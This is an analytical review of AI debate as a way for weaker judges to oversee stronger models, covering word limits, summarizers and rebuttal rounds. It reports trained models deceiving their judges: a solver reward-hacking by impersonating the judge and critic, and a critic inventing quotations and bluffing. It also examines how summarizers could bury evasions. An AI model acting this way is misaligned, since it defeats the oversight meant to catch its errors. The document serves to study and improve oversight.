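The MNIST experiment that inspired feature debates gave early evidence that strict limits can work when the debaters choose well. When Irving and colleagues showed their judge random pixels from a handwritten digit, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. When two debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% and 85.2%. Going from six pixels to four lowered accuracy by 11.2 points with random pixels but only 3.7 points with a debate, and the judge was far more accurate with four chosen pixels than with six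 random ones.

In the 2018 experiment, the debaters had almost no way to manipulate the judge. At each turn, a debater could only point to one of the image's 784 pixels, and it couldn't misreport the pixel's brightness. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about the material they reveal. A debater that can write 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has up to 10⁴⁰⁰ statements to choose from, and some of them may persuade the judge for reasons unrelated to the question.

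Short statements make this kind of manipulation harder, partly because a debater has fewer versions to search. But a 50-word limit still leaves 10²⁰⁰ versions, so the more important effect is probably on techniques that need more space. In 50 words, a debater can't overwhelm a judge with twenty minor complaints or repeat a point until it feels familiar, though it can still invent a quotation.

### Debaters trained on mathematics

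In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with models that could use language in all these ways. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class by reinforcement learning on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a smaller model and was not trained during the experiment. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

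In single-player training, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate training, Bob reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. One model learns both roles. A third version replaces the judge with an answer key, to show roughly how much Alice could improve if the judge never made a mistake. In the other two versions, the researchers used the key to measure results but not to reward the debaters.

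Alice's best accuracy was 72.6% with single-player training, 74.7% with debate training and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single-player version and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider this two-point gain less important than what happened later in training. In the single-player version, Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters most for questions without an answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

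To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

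Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 10 of the incorrect ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.58. If Alice learns to make the judge accept 20 of the 25 incorrect solutions, its accuracy falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.19. In the actual experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily during single-player training and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

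The single-player transcripts show how Alice misled the judge. She wrote with great confidence, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. She also learned to add comments written as if by the judge, or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

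One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128, wrongly assuming that the ninth letter would always be the first one typed after lunch. It might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive later. She then wrote several paragraphs of approval from an imaginary Bob and an imaginary judge, and the real judge accepted her answer.

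The evidence comes from few training runs. The single-player results pool three runs, the debate results pool four, and the answer-key result comes from one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate training did not work this well at first. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge had a verbosity bias, giving longer texts more credit than they deserved. Kenton and colleagues think that training a model to debate will probably teach it to hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

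Another of their results may help explain why. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. A long critique would help Bob on every problem, but he would have to find a real error in each one separately.

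Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques all restored the balance. Training went much the same way at each limit and reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. Alice's solutions had no word limit, so the judge still saw her full working.

A short critique could expose a serious error. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. She worked out that a certain sum had to be at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that bound. In fewer than 100 words, Bob pointed out that at this value a cubic equation in her argument had only one real solution, when she needed three. The judge checked the equation, agreed and ruled against her.

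However, Kenton and colleagues say that the limit keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a longer explanation could help the judge. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that this did little harm on these problems. But in competition mathematics, one wrong step is often enough to make an answer wrong, and Bob was prompted to look for a single decisive error. A critic of a long policy analysis might need to show how several minor weaknesses combine, and 150 words could be far too few.

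Limiting the solver's text was less successful. In a separate single-player experiment, Alice had to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, which was meant to make the solution easier for the judge to check. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell rapidly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

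Word limits also don't make a critic honest. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge that had no hidden reasoning and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Bob, the critic, mostly bluffed this judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem and put his accusations in capital letters. The judge could have checked the quotations against her solution, but was easily swayed.

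### A cap, a penalty and a cut

A designer who wants the judge to read no more than 100 words of critique can set a hard limit in advance, penalize the critic for extra words or cut the finished text. These methods reward different behaviour.

When Bob knows the limit and can't exceed it, every sentence of padding takes the place of a sentence of argument. He does best by making only the point most likely to change the verdict. If that point is a real error, the limit encourages him to state it plainly, but if no honest point would fit, it encourages him to find a dishonest one that does.

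A per-word penalty lets Bob write more when the extra words improve his chances enough. Suppose that a 100-word critique gives him a 40% chance of winning, and that a win scores 1 point. In one debate, he has found a subtle error, and explaining it properly would take another 80 words and raise his chance to 75%. In another, he has found nothing, but 80 words of padding would raise his chance to 50%. If he loses 0.002 points for each extra word, the additional 80 words lower his score by 0.16. He would still write the explanation, which adds 0.35 to his expected score before the penalty, but not the padding, which adds only 0.10. At 0.001 points a word he would write both, and at 0.005 he would write neither. A well-chosen penalty can therefore discourage padding without discouraging explanation, but only if the judge responds more strongly to the explanation. If the judge favors length as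 much as the one in the DeepMind experiment did, perhaps no penalty would achieve this.

Kenton and colleagues combined an instruction with a penalty. The instruction alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because rewards overrode other instructions during training. Bob's usual prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because he got more reward when Alice lost. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her accuracy reached a similar peak.

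An unannounced cut does the most damage to careful explanations. Suppose Bob has trained without a limit and writes a 180-word critique that leads up to the subtle error. If the designer shows the judge only the first 100 words, the judge reads the preparation but never reaches the error. If Bob had padded his critique instead, the missing 80 words would only have repeated what the judge had read.

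If the designer makes the same cut throughout training, Bob will learn from his rewards to move his best material into the first 100 words, much as he would under a hard limit.

A cut at a random point rewards Bob for putting his accusation first and his evidence last. If the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 50th and the 150th word, a sentence that ends at word 60 reaches the judge 90% of the time, and one that ends at word 140 only 10% of the time. The judge will therefore often read the accusation without the evidence. An honest critic and a bluffing one can write the same accusation, so the judge needs the missing evidence to tell them apart.

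## The case for a summary, and the summarizer as a further player

Under a length limit, the debaters decide what to leave out of the judge's reading, whereas with a summary another model decides. The debaters can argue for as long as the question needs, and the judge still has only a page to read. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 80 minutes to read a debate of 20,000 words and two minutes to read a summary of 500. A designer could use the time saved to have people judge forty times as many debates, or to get several opinions on each one. Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges might help against people's biases, but this takes a lot of time if every judge has to read the full debate.

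The summary may also be easier to judge than the debate. Padding and jargon shifted the verdicts on the detective stories, and accusations in capital letters swayed the weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment. A summarizer could leave out the padding, report both sides in the same tone and highlight a point from the fourth round that the judge would otherwise miss. Truncation can't do this because it removes good and bad passages alike.

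### Summarizers in existing systems

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of multi-agent debate, a broader family of methods that includes some without a judge. The studies describe 151 approaches, of which 21.9% include a summarizer and 38.4% a judge. Some give both jobs to one model, so the judge relies on its own summary. In others, the summary goes to the agents who speak next. One design splits the agents into small groups, and each group learns what the others discussed only from shared summaries.

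In 86.1% of the approaches, the agents normally read each other's messages word for word, and in 10.6% they read compressed versions. Motger and colleagues think designers choose full messages mostly by convention, since few studies have compared the alternatives. They report that summaries can cut costs and keep results competitive, but warn that a summary may lose critical details.

Only 2.0% of these approaches store the results of a debate in a model's parameters. In nearly all the others, unlike in the debates considered here, the debaters have no opportunity to learn over thousands of debates what a summarizer tends to keep.

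*Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares summarized and raw history in debates where three agents discussed mathematics and science problems for five rounds. In one version, each agent received the text of all earlier rounds, and in another, it received a summary that the system updated after each round. Across four models and three sets of problems, summaries gave higher accuracy in all twelve combinations, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and used about 70% fewer tokens (words or word fragments). The debates took about 6% longer because writing the summaries took time. The paper's own method, which turns the history into an image and feeds it to the model through a vision encoder, was faster and usually more accurate than either of the other two.

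The comparison is somewhat biased towards summaries, because Wu and colleagues note that one model's context window could no longer hold the raw history by the fifth round, so they had to truncate it. For that model, the summary did better than a truncated transcript, but a complete one might have done better than both. Wu and colleagues also gave the summaries to the debating agents, not to a judge. Their experiment shows that agents can continue a discussion from a summary, but a judge may need to know exactly who avoided which question.

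The savings are different for a judge, too. If *K* agents write solutions of length *L* for *R* rounds, and each agent rereads the whole history before every new round, together they read

K²LR(R − 1)/2

With three agents and five rounds, this comes to 90 solutions. A judge who reads the finished transcript once reads 15. A summarizer would have to read those 15 too, so a summary saves nothing if the judge is a model that costs as much to run as the summarizer and votes once. It saves a lot if the judge is a person or votes eight times on each debate, as the judge in the DeepMind experiment did.

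Wu and colleagues also offer a theory of why compression did so little harm. Different agents' compressed histories lose different details, so the group as a whole still has nearly everything it needs. If each history keeps the relevant information with probability *p*, and the losses are independent, the chance that most of the histories keep it is at least

1 − e^(−2K(p − ½)²)

With *p* at 0.8, seventeen agents are enough for a 95% guarantee. A judge who reads one summary has no such protection, because if that summary leaves out the decisive point, nobody else supplies it.

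### The summarizer in the diagram

When a summary, Z, is added, the five arrows into the verdict, J, lead to Z instead. J gains two new arrows, from Q and Z, so the diagram grows from seventeen arrows to nineteen. Every statement keeps all its paths to the verdict, so A1 still has eight, but each path now passes through the summary.

If truncation hides Bob's last statement, he is indifferent to what he writes there. But if a summarizer reads it, that statement can affect his reward along the path from B2 through Z and J, so he may have an instrumental control incentive over the summary. He now writes for the summarizer as well as the judge. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* examines a chain in which a sender has to persuade each intermediary to reach a final receiver, and describes two natural strategies, aiming at the next person in the chain or at whoever is hardest to persuade. A debater's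 task is easier in one respect, because Bob needn't convince the summarizer that he is right if he can get it to leave out an awkward exchange as unimportant.

Z is a circle if the summarizer follows a fixed rule and a square if it counts as an agent. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues apply this test to a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

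A frozen summarizer is like the thermostat. If the designer brings in a new judge who distrusts one-sided summaries, the model keeps writing the same summaries as before. If the designer retrains it with the new judge and it learns to write more balanced summaries because they earn more reward, the model and its training together pass the test, and Z should be a square.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a system with frozen parameters still acts as if it were pursuing its training reward, so that reward can help predict its behaviour. An off-the-shelf summarizer whose developers rewarded it for pleasing readers may therefore favour pleasing accounts of a debate, even if nobody rewards it for doing so now.

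*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the test on several grounds. The test can give opposite answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the analyst has drawn separate nodes for the rules that govern the other nodes. It also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it sorts systems into agents and non-agents with nothing in between. The paper proposes a continuous measure based on predicting behaviour. Such a measure probably suits summarizers better, since a model with several training objectives might favour a tidy account only slightly.

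### What a summarizer gains by leaving things out

The simplest choice is a fixed compressor, a model that nobody updates while the debaters train. It has no reward, so it has no incentive to omit anything, but it will still have tendencies. It may keep conclusions and drop the exchange that led to them. Debaters will discover these tendencies by trial and error, as they do with a frozen judge, and learn to write so that the compressor keeps their strong points and drops their weak ones. This can help an honest debater too. If Alice writes in one short sentence that Bob hasn't answered her question, the compressor can easily copy it. The result depends on whether it is easier to get an exchange into the summary than to keep it out.

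A designer could instead reward the summarizer when the judge, after reading only the summary, reaches the verdict that a full reading would have produced. The diagram then needs a node for the full-reading verdict, J*, with arrows from the question and the four statements, and the summarizer's diamond has arrows from J and J*. This summarizer gains by omitting anything that would pull the judge away from J*, even if it is true and important. If judges who read the full transcript usually miss an evasion, pointing it out lowers the summarizer's reward. Debaters do best by writing whatever would persuade a full reader, so they face most of the same incentives as with a full transcript, and the full reader's weaknesses still affect the verdict.

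The summarizer can earn this reward most easily by stating who would have won. The judge then only approves a prediction, and the system becomes much like the model of human verdicts that Irving and colleagues proposed to save human time. They argue that such a predictor can be weaker than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. They also argue that developers can check the predictor by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. A designer who wants the judge to weigh reasons would have to forbid the summarizer from naming a winner, but the summarizer might still convey its prediction through emphasis.

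Rewarding the summarizer for the judge's approval sounds similar but has a very different effect. The judge rates the summary without having read the debate, so an omission lowers the rating only if it leaves a visible gap. Suppose the judge gives 8 out of 10 to a clear account of both cases, and 6 to one that also reports a question, a partial answer and a dispute over whether the question was answered. The summarizer learns to leave out the dispute, even though its reward doesn't depend on who wins. Debaters then benefit from making arguments that are easy to summarize clearly, which favours the side with the simpler story. A debater who lies also benefits, because the confusing exchange is often the one that exposed the lie.

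The summarizer might also share weights with the debaters. One model already played both solver and critic in the DeepMind experiment, and giving it a third role would take little extra work. If the summarizer receives the same reward as one debater, it gains by omitting everything that hurts that debater's side, and the judge would be reading something close to a closing statement presented as a neutral summary.

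Every update to the debaters also changes the summarizer, even if the summaries earn no reward. A model that has learned to treat evasion as a normal part of debating may leave it out of its summaries. The debaters can also predict what the summarizer will keep, because they would probably keep the same things. In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so neither side has a permanent advantage. But in each debate, such omissions help whichever side has something to hide.

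The agent test needs care here because the summarizer shares weights with the debaters. If the judge starts responding differently to summaries, the debaters learn different things, which changes the shared weights and therefore the summaries. This would happen even if nobody had rewarded the summaries, so an analyst would also have to check whether they change in a direction that increases reward.

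Irving and colleagues discuss a related danger in a proposal to let each debater see the other's internal activations. Alice could learn to adjust her own thoughts to change what Bob does, so they want training to treat the activations as fixed inputs. A designer could similarly separate the roles by saving a copy of the model before debate training and using only that copy to write summaries. Debate training wouldn't change the copy, but the debaters would start out understanding it unusually well.

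### Burying the evasion

Assume that a judge who reads a summary is right 70% of the time if it mentions Bob's evasion, as with the full transcript in the earlier example, and 50% if it doesn't, as with only the closing statements. When the summarizer omits the evasion in a share *s* of debates, the judge's accuracy is

0.7(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.7 − 0.2s

Raising the omission rate from 20% to 80% lowers the judge's accuracy from 66% to 54%. A liar who can get the exchange omitted that much more often therefore lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points without becoming any more convincing to the judge.

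Bob still has no reason to admit the flaw. If the summarizer omits admissions as often as evasions, he wins 0.5*s* of the debates by admitting and 0.3 + 0.2*s* by evading, so evading is better unless the summarizer omits everything. Alice's incentives change more. Asking the question raises her chance of winning by 16 points at the lower omission rate but only 4 points at the higher one, so she has less reason to ask when the summarizer omits more exchanges.

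The next table adds a panel of five judges who read the same summary and vote. Their mistakes are assumed to be independent, except for those caused by what the summary omits.

| Evasions omitted | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% |
| 20% | 66% | 77% |
| 80% | 54% | 57% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

With a 20% omission rate, five people who read the summary and vote do better than one person who reads the whole debate. At the reading speed assumed above, they take ten minutes in total instead of 80. This is probably the best argument for summaries. But a vote can correct only the judges' own mistakes. When the summary leaves out the evasion, all five are guessing, and the liar's gain from burying it rises from 12 points to 20.

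A good summary could do better than the table suggests. If it describes the evasion so clearly that a single judge is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 0.8 − 0.3*s*. The summary then beats the full transcript if the summarizer omits fewer than a third of the evasions.

These figures are for a judge who infers nothing when a summary reports no evasion. If exactly one side evades in every debate, and the summarizer always reports Alice's evasions and never Bob's, a judge who knows this can conclude from such a summary that Bob evaded, so the bias does no harm. A frozen judge may never draw that conclusion. If some debates contain no evasion, even a judge who knows about the bias can infer less from a summary that reports none.

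### Intermediaries with interests of their own

Economists have studied biased intermediaries in models of cheap talk, where an informed expert sends a costless, unverifiable message to a receiver, who then acts on it. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) let the message pass through a chain of intermediaries who may each want to influence the receiver. They first consider pure strategies, in which nobody randomizes, and find that intermediaries cannot improve the flow of information and that their order makes no difference. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) also shows that making an intermediary more biased in the same direction never makes new outcomes possible and may rule some out. On this account, a designer should look for the least biased summarizer.

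The conclusion changes if an intermediary sometimes alters messages at random. Suppose a bridge needs either no repairs or repairs costing 1 million, with equal probability. An engineer knows which, and an official sets the budget. The official wants the budget to match the cost, and the engineer wants it to be 0.6 million higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want. When no repairs are needed, the engineer wants 0.6 million, which is closer to 1 million than to zero, so the engineer asks for repairs either way. The official learns nothing, budgets 0.5 million every time and has an average squared error of 0.25.

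Now suppose a clerk carries the reports and changes one in three requests for repairs into a report that none are needed. When the official hears that no repairs are needed, there is still a one in four chance that they are, so the official budgets 0.25 million. The engineer wants 0.6 million when no repairs are needed and now gets closer to that by telling the truth, so the engineer reports honestly. The official's average squared error falls to 0.125, half of what it was, even though the clerk corrupts some of the messages.

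The clerk might do this out of self-interest. A clerk who wants a budget 0.375 million below the cost would want 0.625 million for a bridge that needs repairs. That is exactly halfway between 0.25 and 1, so the clerk doesn't mind which report the official receives. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes the same effect in a ministry, where a senior official can improve on direct communication by filtering a junior's reports if the two have opposed biases.

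*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator would serve the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one. *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* (Ivanov, 2014) gives a condition under which mediation helps, and it covers cases like the bridge, where direct messages would be worthless. Ambrus and colleagues address the objection that an indifferent clerk has no reason to alter exactly one report in three. They argue that if the other players are slightly unsure of the clerk's preferences, a clerk with a definite preference every time can produce nearly the same behaviour on average.

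This offers little reassurance when choosing a summarizer. The clerk helps by giving a self-interested expert a reason to be honest, which the opponent is already supposed to do in a debate. The clerk's bias also has to be the right size, whereas a summarizer's bias is a by-product of whatever its training rewarded. The official also has to know how often the clerk alters reports and discount them correctly. A human judge might manage this roughly, but there is no assurance that a frozen model would do it at all.

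### Challenges, paired summaries and payment for agreement

The debaters know what a summary has left out, so a designer can let them object. Irving and colleagues wanted one debater to write a summary that was open to challenge, but a separate model could also write it. Both debaters read the summary before the judge does. If it omits Bob's evasion, Alice points to B1, and the judge reads her question and his reply. This raises her chance of winning from 50% to 70%, so she would challenge even if doing so lowered her score by 0.1 points. Bob would not accept that penalty for an objection that did not improve his chance of winning.

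Challenges could also change what the summarizer writes. Suppose that leaving out the quarrel adds 0.2 to its approval score, and that Alice always challenges the omission and succeeds 80% of the time. If the summarizer loses more than 0.25 for each successful challenge, the omission lowers its score on average. It then does better by mentioning the evasion from the start, and the judge will rarely have to read anything more.

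The balance of a summary is harder to challenge than a single omission. If the summarizer writes that Bob answered 12 of Alice's 20 questions, Alice can dispute the count for the first ten and then for a smaller group, as in the prime-counting debate. But if the summarizer describes his answers as broadly responsive, any one answer she points to may fit that description.

Each side could instead have its own summarizer. Alice's summarizer has an incentive to report Bob's evasion, so if it omits the exchange 20% of the time, the judge hears about it in 80% of debates whatever Bob's summarizer does. But Bob's summarizer can claim that he answered the question, which leaves the judge with two conflicting accounts, much like two closing statements. If the judge is then right 60% of the time after hearing about the evasion, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 58%. That is better than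 with a single summarizer that omits 80% of evasions, but worse than with one that omits 20%.

Two summarizers with the same bias can sometimes deter each other from lying. In an appendix example from Ambrus and colleagues, a receiver wants to match an unknown number between 0 and 1. The sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.1 above the number, while two intermediaries, who relay the sender's report, want it to be 0.8 above. The sender reports whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A lone intermediary would always report "above". But if the sender tells both intermediaries and the receiver chooses 0 when their reports conflict, neither can gain by lying alone, because both dislike 0.

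For debate, this suggests having two models summarize the same transcript separately and penalizing both if they disagree. That penalty doesn't transfer directly to summarizers on opposite sides, because any verdict would favor one side. Disagreement would need some other consequence, such as checking the disputed passage and reducing the reward for whichever summary misreported it. Two copies of one model might also leave out the same exchange, in which case comparing their summaries wouldn't reveal the omission.

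Rewarding the summarizer for agreement with full readings doesn't require anyone to notice the omission, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose full readings would give the right verdict in 70 out of 100 debates, and the summaries lead to the same verdict as a full reading in 90. If the ten differences fall at random, the summaries give the right verdict in 66 debates on average. If all ten fall on debates that a full reader would have judged correctly, the number drops to 60, and if they all fall on the full reader's mistakes, it rises to 80.

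The differences probably won't stay random once the debaters train against the summarizer. A lying debater gains by finding ways to write that would fool a reader of the summary but not a reader of the full transcript, so the differences will tend to occur where they do the most harm. The designer would have to keep training the summarizer on the debaters' newest transcripts.

The summarizer's reward could also depend on how closely the judge's stated probability after reading the summary matches the one after reading the full transcript, instead of only on whether the verdicts match. An omission that lowers the judge's confidence in Alice from 90% to 60% would then reduce the reward, even though it leaves the verdict unchanged. Either scheme requires a judge to read full transcripts, though a random sample of debates may be enough if the summarizer can't tell in advance which ones it contains.

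## Whether later rounds change the judge's verdict

Cutting or summarizing a debate transcript can hide the later rounds, which does no immediate harm if the judge would give the same verdict either way. People who want the judge to read everything expect later rounds to expose false claims made in earlier ones, while those who would cut the transcript expect the first objection to have most of the influence on the verdict. Recent experiments mostly support cutting when the debate is already finished, but they don't show how debaters would write if nobody ever read a reply.

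### Removing the rebuttals from finished debates

The most direct test is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal. The same model plays proposer and critic. The proposer answers a question, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of speeches, at the same time in each round, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The critic can win by agreeing with an answer that the judge accepts, so it doesn't have to attack.

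Elasky and colleagues compared four formats. In full debate, the judge reads everything. In openings-only debate, the judge reads the answer and the critic's first statement. In consultancy, which has no critic, the judge reads the answer and the proposer's speeches defending it. In openings-only consultancy, the judge reads only the answer. The judge always sees the whole problem, so the critic's job is to help it check an answer, not to supply missing evidence.

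The questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. To score the judges, the researchers used macro-F1. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict correctly, FP the times it gave it wrongly and FN the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 75% accurate, but its two scores are 0.86 and 0, for a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

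| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain of debate over consultancy | Same verdict without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 93.6% |
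| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 86.6% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three pairings. In the other two, the differences could be due to chance, though the experiment might have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points.

The last column compares full debate with openings-only debate. The rebuttals changed 1 of 120 verdicts in the Gemini pairing, 7 of 119 in the Opus pairing and 36 of 976 in the larger Qwen pairing, and these changes made the judges no more accurate overall. Essentially all of the gain in accuracy came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the rebuttals roughly halved the number of tokens the models processed.

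Later text does affect these judges when there is no critic. Adding the proposer's speeches to a bare answer changed 28% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts and 35% of Opus 4.5's. Both judges then rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. With Opus 4.5, wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of all cases to 2.5%, while wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. An explanation helps the judge recognize a correct rule but also makes an incorrect one look better. Since the judges weren't ignoring long transcripts, the rebuttals were probably ineffective because the critic's opening had already given the judges what they could use.

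The size of debate's gain over consultancy is less certain than the agreement between the two kinds of debate. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example through the code and to distrust the proposer's defence. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points from debate, because the judge did better in consultancy. A stronger judge alone reduced the gain to 3.3 points, and both changes together reduced it to 1.9, which could be chance. Openings-only debate scored about 0.85 every time.

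The simpler prompt also removed a small disadvantage of full debate. With the original prompt, the judge sometimes reported a nonexistent bug after reading the speeches, even though both debaters had correctly said the code worked.

### When one critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just reporting it.

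Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained from debate. After reading the critic's opening, those judges scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic outscored the judge by less than a point or not at all, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critic.

To study the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The judges that benefited checked in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% to 82% of cases when there was no critic, but in only 16% with the critic's opening and 31% with the full debate. No human reviewed a sample of these labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

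One of gpt-oss-20B's mistakes shows how a judge can mishandle evidence from a later round. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic raised this input in its final speech, although it misreported what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table that gave the program a special case for 0, though the code had none, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Cutting the final speech would have removed the counterexample and led to the same wrong verdict.

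The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairings and both conditions fail together in two of them. The tasks also suit a single critique, since one failing input proves that a program is wrong and one wrong cell makes a puzzle solution wrong. A dispute that depends on several pieces of evidence may need more exchanges. In Michael and colleagues' study, for example, human judges asked for 2.7 rounds on average in debates about stories they couldn't read.

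### A third turn in debates that train the debaters

Nobody trained the debaters in these pairings on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters this way in the DeepMind experiments on mathematics, and compared debates of one, two and three turns. In the third turn, Alice rebuts Bob's critique, and she receives the same reward for the rebuttal as for her solution.

Preliminary experiments with the standard judge showed no advantage from adding the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge already performing well with two turns.

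A repeat of the comparison used the weakened judge, which was unlikely to solve the problems by itself because it gave short replies and had no hidden reasoning. This time, each extra turn helped. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest with three turns and deteriorated fastest with one, and Alice's accuracy was also highest with three turns and lowest with one. When she trained under the weakened judge with the rebuttal included, Alice became nearly as accurate as she did under the standard judge with two turns.

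The rebuttals were unpleasant to read. Alice used bold type and capital letters and made accusations against Bob, who was already inventing quotations from her solution. But the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics than it had after two turns. Kenton and colleagues also report that Alice's first turn was better, and they treat both improvements as tentative evidence that extra turns can help.

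This result seems to conflict with the one from the finished debates, where rebuttals didn't improve even the weakest judge's accuracy. The critics' behaviour may explain the difference. A rebuttal is most useful when the critic has attacked a correct answer, which happened in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates and 3.5% of those in the larger Qwen pairing. But Bob hardly ever conceded late in training, and roughly three-quarters of Alice's solutions were correct at her best, so most debates would have contained an objection to a correct solution.

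The smaller Qwen pairing partly supports this explanation. Its critic wrongly objected in 10.7% of debates, the highest rate of the five pairings, and its rebuttals changed the most verdicts. The judge went from rejecting the answer to accepting it in 104 debates, and from accepting to rejecting in 28. Wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% of debates to 7.5%, but wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, so the judge made about as many errors as before. The proposer's replies persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. For a rebuttal to help, the critic must have raised a false objection, and the judge must be able to tell a good reply from a bad one.

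In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n selection to improve debaters' statements. In this method, a model writes several versions and keeps the one that scores best, which imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, rounds with a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little.

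That fits the finding that one ordinary critique can be enough, but that finding may not hold over long training. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, debate training with a frozen critic did no better than training without one. The team concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice. A fixed critic may be good enough for Alice's early solutions but miss the tricks she learns later.

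### Essays, jailbreaks and human readers

A second round seems to make the judge's verdict worse on some tasks. Keramati and colleagues used debates to score essays, with the judge hearing about strengths and weaknesses and scoring one trait at a time, such as organization. They measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

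When the judge read arguments from both sides, a second round lowered agreement on all ten traits tested across two sets of essays. Agreement on the quality of the ideas fell from 0.48 to 0.14 in one set and from 0.57 to 0.17 in the other. Keramati and colleagues suggest that longer debates drift off topic, become repetitive and contain more contradictions, though they didn't test this.

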